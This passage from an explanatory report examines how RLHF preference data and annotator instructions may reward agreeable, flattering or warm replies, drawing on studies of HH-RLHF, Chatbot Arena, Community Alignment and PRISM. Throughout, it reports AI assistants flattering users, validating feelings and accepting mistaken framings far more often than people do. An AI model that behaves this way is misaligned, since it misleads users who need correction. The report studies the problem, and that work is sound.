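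The evaluation instructions do allow exceptions. An annotator should prefer the more helpful reply if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task isn't in a high-stakes area such as therapy, medicine or law. For borderline cases, the instructions suggest asking which reply you would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. That is a sensible question, but the answer depends on the annotator's taste, and annotators who would rather be told that their poem is finished may reward replies that say so.

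Annotators can reward accuracy only if they recognize it. The HH-RLHF instructions ask workers to fact-check specific claims and to treat web links with great suspicion. Yet Bai and colleagues say they didn't expect workers to check much, and workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work. Clicking a link takes a few seconds, so workers seem unlikely to have put more effort into checking claims about nutrition or history.

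DeepMind made replies easier to check by showing raters the passage that Sparrow had found on the web. Before choosing a reply, raters also had to say whether each one was plausible and whether the passage supported it. They could still choose an inaccurate reply, but if they had just marked it as unsupported, they would do so knowingly.

OpenAssistant tells rankers to put correct replies first, then replies that admit to not knowing, then incorrect ones. This should discourage bluffing if rankers can spot it. Contributors labeling a single reply are told to research its accuracy and skip the task if they can't determine whether it is accurate. HelpSteer2 lets annotators mark themselves as unsure about correctness, and tells them to rate a reply that declines for lack of internet access above one that makes things up.

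Because HelpSteer2 collects separate scores, its annotators never have to decide how much accuracy a helpful manner is worth. The developers decide later. For one reward model, which predicts the annotators' ratings, NVIDIA combined the predictions like this:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

Each rating runs from 0 to 4. The researchers chose the weights, including how much helpfulness counts relative to correctness, by searching for the ones that worked best on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two replies. Wang and colleagues later trained one model on all five ratings and another on helpfulness alone, and the second did slightly better on the same test (93.0% against 92.4%). A developer who uses only the helpfulness ratings has to trust that annotators took errors into account when they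 gave them.

### Leaving it to taste

Other projects avoided defining a good reply. Kirk and colleagues say that PRISM works "without guidelines that characterise 'good' responses", because they wanted to record how opinions differ. Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's annotators to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric.

According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for either reply, declare a draw or reject both as bad. They learn which models wrote the replies only after voting, so a company's reputation can't influence them much. They decide for themselves what makes a reply better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that these votes agree well with those of expert raters, which suggests that visitors aren't choosing at random or on charm alone. The agreement doesn't rule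 out a weakness for flattery, since experts may share it.

These open-ended datasets are better evidence of what people like. If Community Alignment's annotators favor agreeable replies, it isn't because they were told to. HH-RLHF's instructions say the assistant should be friendly, so a preference for friendly replies could come partly from the instructions. A preference for false but agreeable replies would be stronger evidence, because it would go against them. But open-ended instructions are a drawback for a developer who wants an honest assistant, because an annotator can follow them and still pick the more flattering reply.

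### One pair of replies under three sets of instructions

A user with a heavy cold writes, "I'm taking some antibiotics left over from last year. They'll kill the virus, won't they?" Reply A says, "You poor thing! Yes, they should clear it up in a few days. Get plenty of rest." Reply B, which is correct but rather rude, says, "No. Antibiotics don't kill viruses. Stop taking them."

The table gives a plausible reading of three sets of instructions. The answer depends partly on whether the annotator shares the user's mistake.

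| Instructions | Annotator knows the facts | Annotator shares the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's final evaluations | B | A |
| HH-RLHF | B, or a near tie | B after a fact check, otherwise A |
| Community Alignment | Either | Probably A |

An informed annotator following InstructGPT's evaluation instructions can't really choose reply A, because it is false and the exception for very helpful replies doesn't cover medical subjects. The priorities for the training data make the choice less clear. If annotators used the same definition of helpfulness, they would have looked for clear language and an answer to the question, which both replies offer. One annotator could reasonably say that false reassurance doesn't help anyone with a cold, while another could choose A for its sympathy and still claim to have put helpfulness first.

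Under the HH-RLHF instructions, the worker must take care not to reward a falsehood, which counts heavily against A. But B is neither polite nor friendly, and it doesn't suggest asking a doctor or pharmacist, as the instructions recommend for important or sensitive questions. Because both responses have serious problems, a worker might record only the weakest possible preference for B, which Anthropic would have left out of the dataset. B's correction would then have no effect on training, even though the worker judged the facts correctly.

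Community Alignment's annotators can pick whichever reply they prefer. An annotator who knows about antibiotics may still feel that reply B is the wrong way to talk to a sick person.

Under HelpSteer2's scoring, which response wins can depend on what the annotator knows. Suppose an informed annotator generously gives A 4 for helpfulness but 0 for correctness, and gives B 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness. If both get 4 for coherence and 1 for complexity, and A gets one point more than B for verbosity, the formula above gives B 7.5 and A 4.55. A's sympathetic tone doesn't make up for its error. An annotator who believes that antibiotics kill viruses might instead give A 4 for both helpfulness and correctness, and B 1 and 0. With the other scores unchanged, A then wins by 7.75 to 3. No weighting of the scores fixes this, because the ratings themselves are wrong.

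(Sparrow's rules would count against both replies. They forbid medical advice and tell the chatbot to suggest asking a doctor.)

A third reply could have read, "Sorry you're feeling so rough! Antibiotics won't help with a cold, though, so it's best to stop and check with a pharmacist." It would beat the other two under nearly any of these instructions. But annotators can only choose among the replies they are shown, and when the kind reply gives the wrong answer, annotators who choose it for its kindness also reward the wrong answer.

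### Standards that annotators pick up on the job

Annotators learn from conversation and practice as well as written instructions. Anthropic's researchers were in touch with their selected workers every day on Slack, where they gave guidance and discussed difficult cases. Raters for DeepMind's Sparrow first did five to ten practice tasks, and after each one they saw the correct answer and an explanation of the expert's choice. DeepMind then used data only from raters who got at least 75% of its comprehension checks right.

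Meta used entrance tests to select annotators. In one, candidates graded and ranked replies to 31 questions that Meta's team had already answered, and passed only if they agreed with the team on more than 26. Meta's paper summarizes its helpfulness guidelines in one sentence. The test may have shaped the data as much as those guidelines did, because it selected people who already shared the team's taste. If the team liked cheerful replies, the annotators who passed would too, even if no guideline mentioned cheerfulness. OpenAI also screened candidates on how well their rankings matched those of its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

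Annotators still disagreed. Sparrow's raters, after their tutorials and checks, agreed on the best of three replies about 67% of the time. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people judged most pairs, and their agreement on the direction and strength of the preference was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.878 by keeping only the three most similar judgments for each pair, then discarding pairs on which people still disagreed widely or had no overall preference. This makes the data more consistent, but if people split over whether a warm reply is better than a blunt one, those pairs are among the most likely to be discarded.

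### What companies keep private

Even developers of open models don't publish all their human preference data and collection methods, as Lambert notes, and companies that sell closed models have less reason to publish theirs. In Lambert's account, a developer usually hires a data vendor, and the two agree on intricate written instructions covering priorities and special cases. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches, and a small contract costs about half a million dollars. The standard terms often prohibit the developer from releasing the data.

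Outsiders therefore can't tell whether today's annotators are told to mark down flattery. Such a rule would be easy to add, and at least one company probably did so after the trouble over ChatGPT's flattering update in 2025, but this is a guess.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their assistants' behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec has a section against sycophancy, which says that the assistant is there to help users, not to flatter them or agree with them all the time. It also says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a user who asks for criticism should get it. When OpenAI released the first version in 2024, it said it intended the document to guide researchers and the people who provide feedback for RLHF. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also rules out flattery and says that Claude should be tactful,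 but not at the expense of the truth. Anthropic said that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies, so in that case the annotator is a language model.

Neither document shows what a paid annotator sees on the screen. A contractor may work from a short checklist based on the Model Spec, or from one written for an unrelated project. Some feedback also comes from people who aren't paid annotators. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it used thumbs-up ratings in the 2025 update, but those ratings came from ordinary users, few of whom will have read the rule.

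## Whether annotators prefer replies that agree with the user

Users are often right, so an annotator who picks the reply that agrees more with the user may be rewarding accuracy rather than flattery. To find out whether annotators like agreement for its own sake, researchers have to look at which replies annotators choose when the user is wrong. The best-known study, by Sharma and colleagues, did not separate out those cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did in October 2026, and found that the answer depended heavily on the dataset.

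### A regression on 15,000 choices

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and tried to predict the annotators' choices from features of the replies. They used Claude 2 to generate the features, such as being polite, funny, concise or truthful. GPT-4 then compared the replies in each pair on every feature and could rate them as similar. Two of the comparisons covered agreement with the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, one for those the user had stated and one for those the user had implied. The researchers report these two as a single feature, for a total of 23.

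They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …)

Each φ (phi) represents one feature and is +1 if reply A has more of it, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if the two are similar. Each α (alpha) is the weight of that feature, which the regression estimates from the annotators' choices. The regression is Bayesian, so it starts from an assumption about the weights and revises it using the data. Here the assumption was that every weight is probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive.

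The formula picked the annotator's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, did so in about 72%.

Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors of which reply annotators chose. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data, in six different ways, and when they dropped one feature at a time, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. But even the strongest feature changed the probability of a choice by only about 6 points. If two replies match on every feature, all the terms in the formula are zero and each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. Adding a feature with a weight of 0.24 to one reply raises its chance to sigmoid(0.24), or 56%. The weights add up, so a reply that is ahead on three such features would be chosen 67% of the time.

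Accuracy doesn't always count for much more than the six-point preference for agreement. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user of average tastes would pick a reply with a perfect accuracy score over an otherwise similar one scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. A reply that is longer by one standard deviation wins 60% of the time, and 16% of users put no weight on accuracy. The two studies measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but an annotator's preference for agreement seems to matter about as much as a modest difference in accuracy.

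Annotators in HH-RLHF also favored truthful replies. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A reply that agrees gains the weight for agreement but loses the weight for truthfulness. If the two weights were equal, the formula would predict an even split between that reply and one that corrects the user. The formula uses the same weight for agreement whether or not the user is right, so it can't show whether annotators care less about agreement when the user is mistaken.

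GPT-4's questions also lumped preferences together with beliefs. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, a recipe for bean chili agrees with the user's stated preferences better than one for beef stew. An annotator who picks the chili is simply rewarding a reply that took account of the request, and some of the effect Sharma and colleagues found may be of this kind. (When they tested false beliefs directly, with 266 misconceptions, people tended to prefer a helpful correction, though less reliably for the harder ones.)

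### Sorting the claims and the replies

Bhattacharjee and colleagues drew up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and graded the 41,783 in which the user makes at least one claim. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labeled each claim and placed each reply on the seven-step scale. Suppose a user writes, "Goldfish only remember things for three seconds, so a small bowl is fine for ours." Both halves of the sentence are wrong, and the replies might run like this:

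| Score | Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge | "That's a myth. Goldfish remember things for months, and a small bowl is bad for them." |
| 1 | Soft challenge | "They may remember more than people think, so you could consider a bigger tank." |
| 2 | Clarifying question | "How big is the bowl, and does it have a filter?" |
| 3 | Neutral | "Some owners use bowls and others use tanks." |
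| 4 | Omission | "Feed it once a day and change some of the water every week." |
| 5 | Implicit validation | "For a small bowl, choose one with a wide opening." |
| 6 | Explicit validation | "Yes, a small bowl is fine. It won't remember being bored!" |

The claims get their own labels. A claim is valid if good evidence supports it, partially valid if it lacks an important qualification, and invalid if the evidence refutes it. It is unsupported if evidence could support it but doesn't (the researchers' example is that turmeric cures arthritis), and contested if experts disagree. Religious and value-based claims have a separate label because evidence isn't the right way to judge them. A claim about the user's life, such as "My boss yelled at me today", is unverifiable.

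The judge can use both labels to flag inappropriate agreement, where a reply fails to challenge a claim that needs correction, and inappropriate pushback, where a reply strongly challenges a valid claim. Inappropriate agreement is close to what other researchers call sycophancy.

To check the judge, three of the researchers separately labeled whether each of 299 replies contained inappropriate agreement, then discussed their disagreements and settled their final labels. The judge matched the majority on 275 of the 299 replies (92%). In all 24 mismatches, the judge flagged a reply that the majority considered acceptable. The judge also matched the labels of a group of experts on 92 of 99 further examples.

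That is a good result for the flags, but the study's main finding depends on a finer judgment of which of two replies agrees more with the user. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same pairs, any two of the three models gave the same answer (the first reply, the second or a tie) only 54% to 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.29 and 0.41, so the label on any single pair is unreliable.

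Random errors would shrink an average preference instead of creating one, and all three models rated the chosen replies as agreeing more with the user, on average, in every dataset. A shared bias would be more serious. For instance, all three might rate a fluent, thorough reply as more supportive of the user than a curt one, when annotators picked it for its thoroughness.

### How large the preference is

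The agreeability gap is how often the chosen reply is the more agreeing one, minus how often it is the less agreeing one.

| Dataset | Chosen reply agrees more | Tie | Chosen reply agrees less | Agreeability gap | Wins for the more agreeing reply, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

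The last column is the more agreeing reply's wins divided by its wins plus losses. In HH-RLHF, that is 35.5 / (35.5 + 24.9), or 59%. The figure for Chatbot Arena is also 59%, so its gap between wins and losses is smaller because it has more ties, not because its annotators prefer agreement less. In Community Alignment, the more agreeing reply wins only slightly more than half of the comparisons that aren't ties.

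These are raw counts, not adjusted for length, accuracy or tone. A direct answer often scores higher on the scale than a clarifying question, so an annotator who just wants an answer can appear to prefer agreement. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for such features but did not consider whether the user was right. The two studies have different weaknesses but find a preference of roughly similar size in HH-RLHF, so the preference there is more likely to be real.

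Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that, in Community Alignment, annotators chose the single most agreeing of the four replies only 5.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence against a preference for agreement than it seems, because an annotator choosing at random would pick that reply at most a quarter of the time, and less often if replies sometimes tied for most agreeing. Such ties are common in this dataset, so 5.3% could be close to the rate expected from annotators who don't care about agreement.

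### When the user is wrong

The gaps vary with the kind of claim the user makes. For example, a user might make the false moral or interpersonal claim that reading a spouse's messages is fine because married people have no right to privacy.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
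| Contested, about facts | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| False, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF fairly well, since its annotators favored agreement with valid claims and showed little preference when a moral or interpersonal claim was false. It doesn't fit Chatbot Arena, where visitors seem to have liked agreement most when a good friend would have disagreed with them. The largest gap in the table is for Chatbot Arena's false moral and interpersonal claims.

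Some of these figures rest on few comparisons. The researchers report any group with more than 100 comparisons. In a group of about that size, with ties in half the pairs, chance could move the gap by about 14 points in either direction. The +23.4% gap is larger than that, but the +3.4% and −2.3% gaps could be due to chance.

The groups are also somewhat imprecise. Users make more than two claims per conversation on average, and each conversation is grouped by its least valid claim. A conversation in the "false, moral or interpersonal" row may therefore combine a reasonable complaint about a sister with a false statement about inheritance law.

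The judge's flags for inappropriate agreement provide another measure of how annotators rate replies to mistaken users. In HH-RLHF, only the chosen reply was flagged in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected reply in 6.4%, a gap of +2.3 points (the percentages are rounded). The gap is +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. The researchers interpret these small gaps as a sign that the preference for agreement weakens when agreement is inappropriate.

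But most of the shrinkage comes from ties, because in at least 80% of pairs the judge flagged both replies or neither. Without the ties, annotators chose the reply with inappropriate agreement 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Those figures are only slightly lower than the ones for agreement in general. (They may be a little too high as estimates for real sycophancy, since the judge flags some replies that people consider acceptable.)

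Annotators were much less tolerant of the opposite mistake, challenging a valid claim. When only one reply did this, they chose it 41% of the time in HH-RLHF, 39% in Community Alignment and 26% in Chatbot Arena. On average, annotators penalized needless contradiction but not misplaced agreement. Training an assistant on their choices would therefore discourage it from challenging valid claims but do little to encourage it to correct false ones.

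### Defensive users and high stakes

The judge also rated how open each user was to disagreement. Openness is low when users are defensive or treat the matter as settled, and high when they invite criticism. For valid claims, the gap was larger when openness was low than when it was high in all three datasets: 19.3% versus 13.9% in HH-RLHF, 21.8% versus 13.4% in Chatbot Arena, and 8.6% versus 3.2% in Community Alignment.

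This is easiest to understand in Chatbot Arena, where the person who writes the message also casts the vote. Someone who writes as though the matter is settled probably wants agreement, and votes for the reply that gives it. When Arena visitors made a false claim but seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5%, meaning they slightly preferred the reply that challenged them. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that the preference for agreement depends partly on what a user wants at that moment, and that the same person might vote differently on another day.

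As the potential harm from a mistaken reply rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. It stayed near zero in Community Alignment (1.0% and 1.8%).

The warning against rewarding falsehoods in HH-RLHF's instructions may explain part of this. Chatbot Arena visitors have no such instructions, and a person about to borrow money for a risky investment may badly want encouragement. But this is only a guess, because the high-stakes conversations in the two datasets may also be about different subjects. Whatever the cause, the pattern matters for developers who train on votes like those in Chatbot Arena, because the preference for agreement there is about twice as strong where bad advice can do serious damage.

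### Why the datasets disagree

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to how each project asked for judgments. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

Users in the three datasets talk about different things. Claims about facts appear in 92% of HH-RLHF conversations, 86% of those from Chatbot Arena and 59% of those from Community Alignment. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appear in 37% of Community Alignment conversations, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. HH-RLHF has more valid claims than Chatbot Arena, which has more false claims and many more defensive users. Topic can't fully explain Community Alignment's smaller gap, because the gap is smaller even for valid claims about facts. Language doesn't explain it either, because the gap is just as small (+0.7%) in the English part of the dataset.

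The large number of ties in Community Alignment probably matters too. Among its American annotators, 80% of the pairs in which users made valid factual claims were ties, and the gap was only +3.4%. But the more agreeing reply won 59% of the pairs that weren't ties, the same share as in the other two datasets overall.

American annotators also rewarded agreement with false factual claims. The gap was +10.1%, and the more agreeing reply won 60% of the pairs without a tie. For contested claims about the user's character or abilities, the gap was −14.2%, so annotators preferred replies that withheld agreement or disagreed. Both groups are small. The false factual claims provide 375 pairs from only 125 choices, so their gap could easily be off by 10 points. But the results suggest that Community Alignment's average is close to zero partly because its annotators like agreement on some subjects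 and dislike it on others.

An average can also hide disagreement between people. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* reports that a user of average tastes prefers a reply with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the reply without the table. People could likewise have a small average preference for agreement even if many of them find it irritating.

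Another reason for caution about Community Alignment's small gap is that Meta built the dataset and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did their study at Meta. Three of them (Sheynin, Milli and Nickel) had worked on the dataset. They recommend representative annotators and deliberately varied replies, which are Community Alignment's own selling points. The result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge, since Community Alignment has the smallest gap under all three models, one from Anthropic and two from Google. But it doesn't show that the recommended methods produced the small gap. Testing that would require giving the same replies to different groups of annotators under different instructions.

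### People whose side the AI takes

In a preference dataset, the reply that agrees more with the user may also be better informed or better written, so annotators may have preferred it for those reasons. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding in advance whose side the AI will take. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

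In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers rule on whether they behaved badly. The readers had ruled against the poster in all four cases, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Without knowing the verdict, each participant read a reply that either approved of the poster's behavior or agreed with the Reddit readers.

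In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a modified GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants rated the quality of replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher. They trusted the AI 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also became more convinced that they were in the right (25% more in the conversations about their own conflicts) and less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those whose AI had disapproved of their behavior apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those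 whose AI had approved.

Many participants called the approving AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the 2025 version, these participants mentioned objectivity about as often as those whose AI disapproved of them. Better instructions may therefore not fix the problem, because an annotator told to reward honesty may sincerely believe that the flattering reply is the honest one.

The effects on the ratings are modest, given how extreme the contrast was. In the conversations about real conflicts, quality ratings differed by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The margin of error that Cheng and colleagues report implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant with the approving AI would give a higher rating than a random participant with the disapproving AI about 59% of the time, which happens to match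 the figure for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from liking approval and how much from disliking condemnation. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody had established that the participant was at fault. An AI that treats everyone's behavior as morally unacceptable will sometimes be unfair, and people can reasonably rate it lower for that.

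In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected from an even split. The order of the conversations didn't seem to matter. So people do seek out an AI that flatters them even when a neutral one is available, although nearly half of these participants chose one of the other two.

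People who picked the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An annotator told to choose the more useful reply might therefore choose differently from a person looking for company.

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, taking the participant's side raised the quality rating by 0.64 and 0.90 points in the imagined disputes, but by only 0.46 in the real ones. If people were more partial to agreement when judging answers to their own messages, the increase should have been larger in the real disputes. The disputes and replies differed between the experiments, so this isn't a proper test, but it suggests that strangers who judge a reply on a user's behalf can be just as partial.

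### How justified agreement could teach flattery

Even if annotators always preferred a correction when the user was wrong, which the annotators in these datasets did not, a reward model trained on their preferences could still score agreement highly where it is unwarranted.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, one reply agrees with the user and the other disputes what the user said. The user is right in 800 pairs, and annotators choose the agreeing reply in 640 of them (80%). In the 200 pairs where the user is wrong, they choose it in only 80 (40%). Overall, annotators choose the agreeing reply in 720 of the 1,000 pairs.

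A reward model that can distinguish true claims from false ones can learn both preferences. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it would score agreement 1.39 higher than disagreement when the user is right and 0.41 lower when the user is wrong. A reward model that can't distinguish them would learn only the overall 72% preference for agreement, so it would score agreement 0.94 higher in every case, including those where the annotators preferred a correction.

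Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model to test it. The risk is greatest when the user's claim is hard to check. A reward model may well recognize the error when a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It has much less information for judging whether a user's business plan is sound or whether their brother started an argument, so it is likely to favor the kind of reply that annotators usually preferred.

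## Whether annotators prefer warm, informal and confident replies

Annotators can like a reply for its sympathy, humor, reassurance or confidence even if it doesn't agree with the user. These preferences vary more between datasets than the preference for agreement does. Annotators very slightly preferred agreement in all three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, but a joke can make a reply more popular in one dataset and less popular in another.

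### Sympathy and soft advice

Suppose a user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday again. How do I get her to care about me?" One reply offers emotional validation, beginning, "It's completely understandable that you're hurt." Another gives very indirect advice, suggesting that the user could perhaps think about mentioning it at some point. A third lists five ways to make the sister care, without asking whether she forgets everyone's birthday.

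*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats replies that spare the user's feelings as possible cases of "social sycophancy". The idea is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image that people try to maintain in front of others. A reply can protect a user's face by affirming it or by not challenging it. Whether that is excessive depends on the case, since a hurt person may need sympathy.

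The researchers had GPT-4o label whether replies validated the user's feelings, gave indirect advice or accepted the user's framing of the problem. On 150 test examples for each behavior, its labels matched the majority view of three experts at least 83% of the time. They then compared chosen and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice from PRISM, LMSys (a collection of Chatbot Arena conversations) and UltraFeedback. They did the same for 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

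| Behavior | Advice requests: chosen | Advice requests: rejected | HH-RLHF: chosen | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are small but statistically significant, while those in framing are not significant. If the two replies in a pair were no more alike than chance, a five-point difference would mean that annotators prefer a reply with validation to one without it about 55% of the time. Replies to the same message usually resemble each other, so the real figure is probably somewhat higher. Some of the difference may come from length, because a longer reply has more room for a sympathetic opening and annotators often prefer longer replies anyway.

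UltraFeedback doesn't belong in a study of what people like, because a language model made its judgments, but it probably had little effect on the result. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, used 1,404 requests, of which 946 came from PRISM, 359 from LMSys and 99 from UltraFeedback. The advice figures therefore mostly describe PRISM's participants. The earlier version also found no difference between chosen and rejected replies in how often they suggested ways of coping instead of ways to change the situation.

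Assistants differ from people far more than chosen replies differ from rejected ones. On a separate set of 3,027 advice questions, the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies on average, compared with 22% for people answering the same questions. Training can amplify a small preference, so the annotators' choices could still explain part of this gap. The models also accepted the user's framing more often than people did, in 88% of replies compared with 60%, but the annotators' choices are a poor explanation for that difference because they showed no preference for accepting the framing.

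### Optimism, jokes and slang

Movva and colleagues used an automated search for features and found many kinds of tone. They report the difference in win rate between replies with more of a feature and those with less, holding length constant. A difference of +12 points means that the reply with more of the feature wins about 56% of the time and the other about 44%.

| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate |
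|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits critique | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
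| HH-RLHF | Keeps a neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses affirmation or good wishes | 0 |

These are correlations. Even with length held constant, informal replies on Reddit could also be better informed, and some of the smaller effects could be chance. But as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature from preference data whether or not the feature caused the choices. If slang happens to accompany good advice, training may teach an assistant to use slang.

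Reddit votes are a particularly awkward guide for an assistant because they can reward encouragement drawn from personal experience. When somebody writes, "I failed my driving test four times and now I drive a bus," the encouragement works because it happened to them. An assistant that learned to offer such anecdotes would have to invent them.

The HH-RLHF annotators seem to have preferred politeness to enthusiasm. Replies with substantive advice had a win rate 6 points higher than brief, enthusiastic affirmation. Good wishes made no difference to the win rate, but replies with a polite closing question such as "Anything else?" had a win rate 8 points higher.

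To compare the five datasets directly, the researchers had a language model look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs of replies from each. Arena visitors strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations or emojis. In PRISM, dislike of that tone was the largest of all the effects. Flippant jokes raised a reply's win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users preferred replies that took a critical stance and stressed harmful consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators had the opposite preference.

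The subjects people discuss probably explain part of this. PRISM asked for conversations about controversial matters, and a joke that suits a reply about pizza toppings may be offensive in one about abortion. A label such as "informal" may also mean a friendly tone in one dataset and careless writing in another.

### Optimism without agreement

Community Alignment shows most clearly that a preference for pleasant replies needn't be a preference for agreement. Excluding ties, the reply that agreed more with the annotator won about 52% of comparisons, an advantage of roughly 5 points on the scale used above, while the optimistic reply had an advantage of 12 points. The two figures come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but these annotators apparently cared more about a hopeful tone than about having their claims endorsed.

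An optimistic reply can still correct the user. If someone believes that a small bowl is fine for a goldfish, an assistant might reply, "Your fish will need a proper tank, and setting one up is half the fun!" Scoring that reply highly for optimism wouldn't teach an assistant to accept the user's mistake.

The optimism in this dataset is also less like flattery than the short description suggests. In their full description, Movva and colleagues write that the optimistic replies leave out "social and systemic critique", which is criticism of society rather than of the user. The dataset's annotators had an even stronger preference (+36 points) for practical suggestions over replies that turned the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique. Someone who asks how to start a vegetable garden has good reason to prefer a cheerful reply to a critique of land ownership.

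These annotators also disfavored some kinds of replies that sound caring. Replies that focused on emotions and empathy did 5 points worse, and those that prioritized well-being, mindfulness and relaxation did 10 points worse. Replies with actionable steps did 17 points better than those with abstract advice about mindset. Training an assistant on these choices might well make it more upbeat, but would do little to encourage consoling replies.

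### Why pooled datasets send mixed signals

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one dataset has 10,000 pairs of an informal and a formal reply, and its annotators prefer the informal reply in 60% of them. In a second dataset of the same size, the annotators prefer the informal reply in 40%. A reward model fitted to the first dataset would score the informal reply 0.41 higher than the formal one, and a model fitted to the second would score it 0.41 lower. A model fitted to both would score the two styles equally, even though each group of annotators had a preference.

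If the first dataset had 30,000 pairs instead, the informal reply would win 55% overall and score about 0.2 higher. That difference would be half as large as the larger group wanted and in the opposite direction from what the smaller group wanted. The result would depend on how many pairs each project happened to collect, which is no reason to prefer one tone over another.

Because a reward model also sees the prompt, it could learn to score jokes highly in banter and formal language highly in discussions of religion, instead of applying one average preference to both. This is harder when similar prompts appear in both datasets. A question about income tax may look the same whether it comes from an Arena visitor or a PRISM participant, so the reward model can't use the text to determine which audience will judge the reply. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel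 out or affect the assistant in unexpected ways, because standard RLHF doesn't represent disagreement between annotators.

### Enthusiasm in Arena votes

Companies have a reason to care about tone because a more appealing style could raise a model's rank on Arena's public leaderboard without improving its answers. Chen, Chiang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of style and answer quality in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 post on the blog of LMArena, which runs the site.

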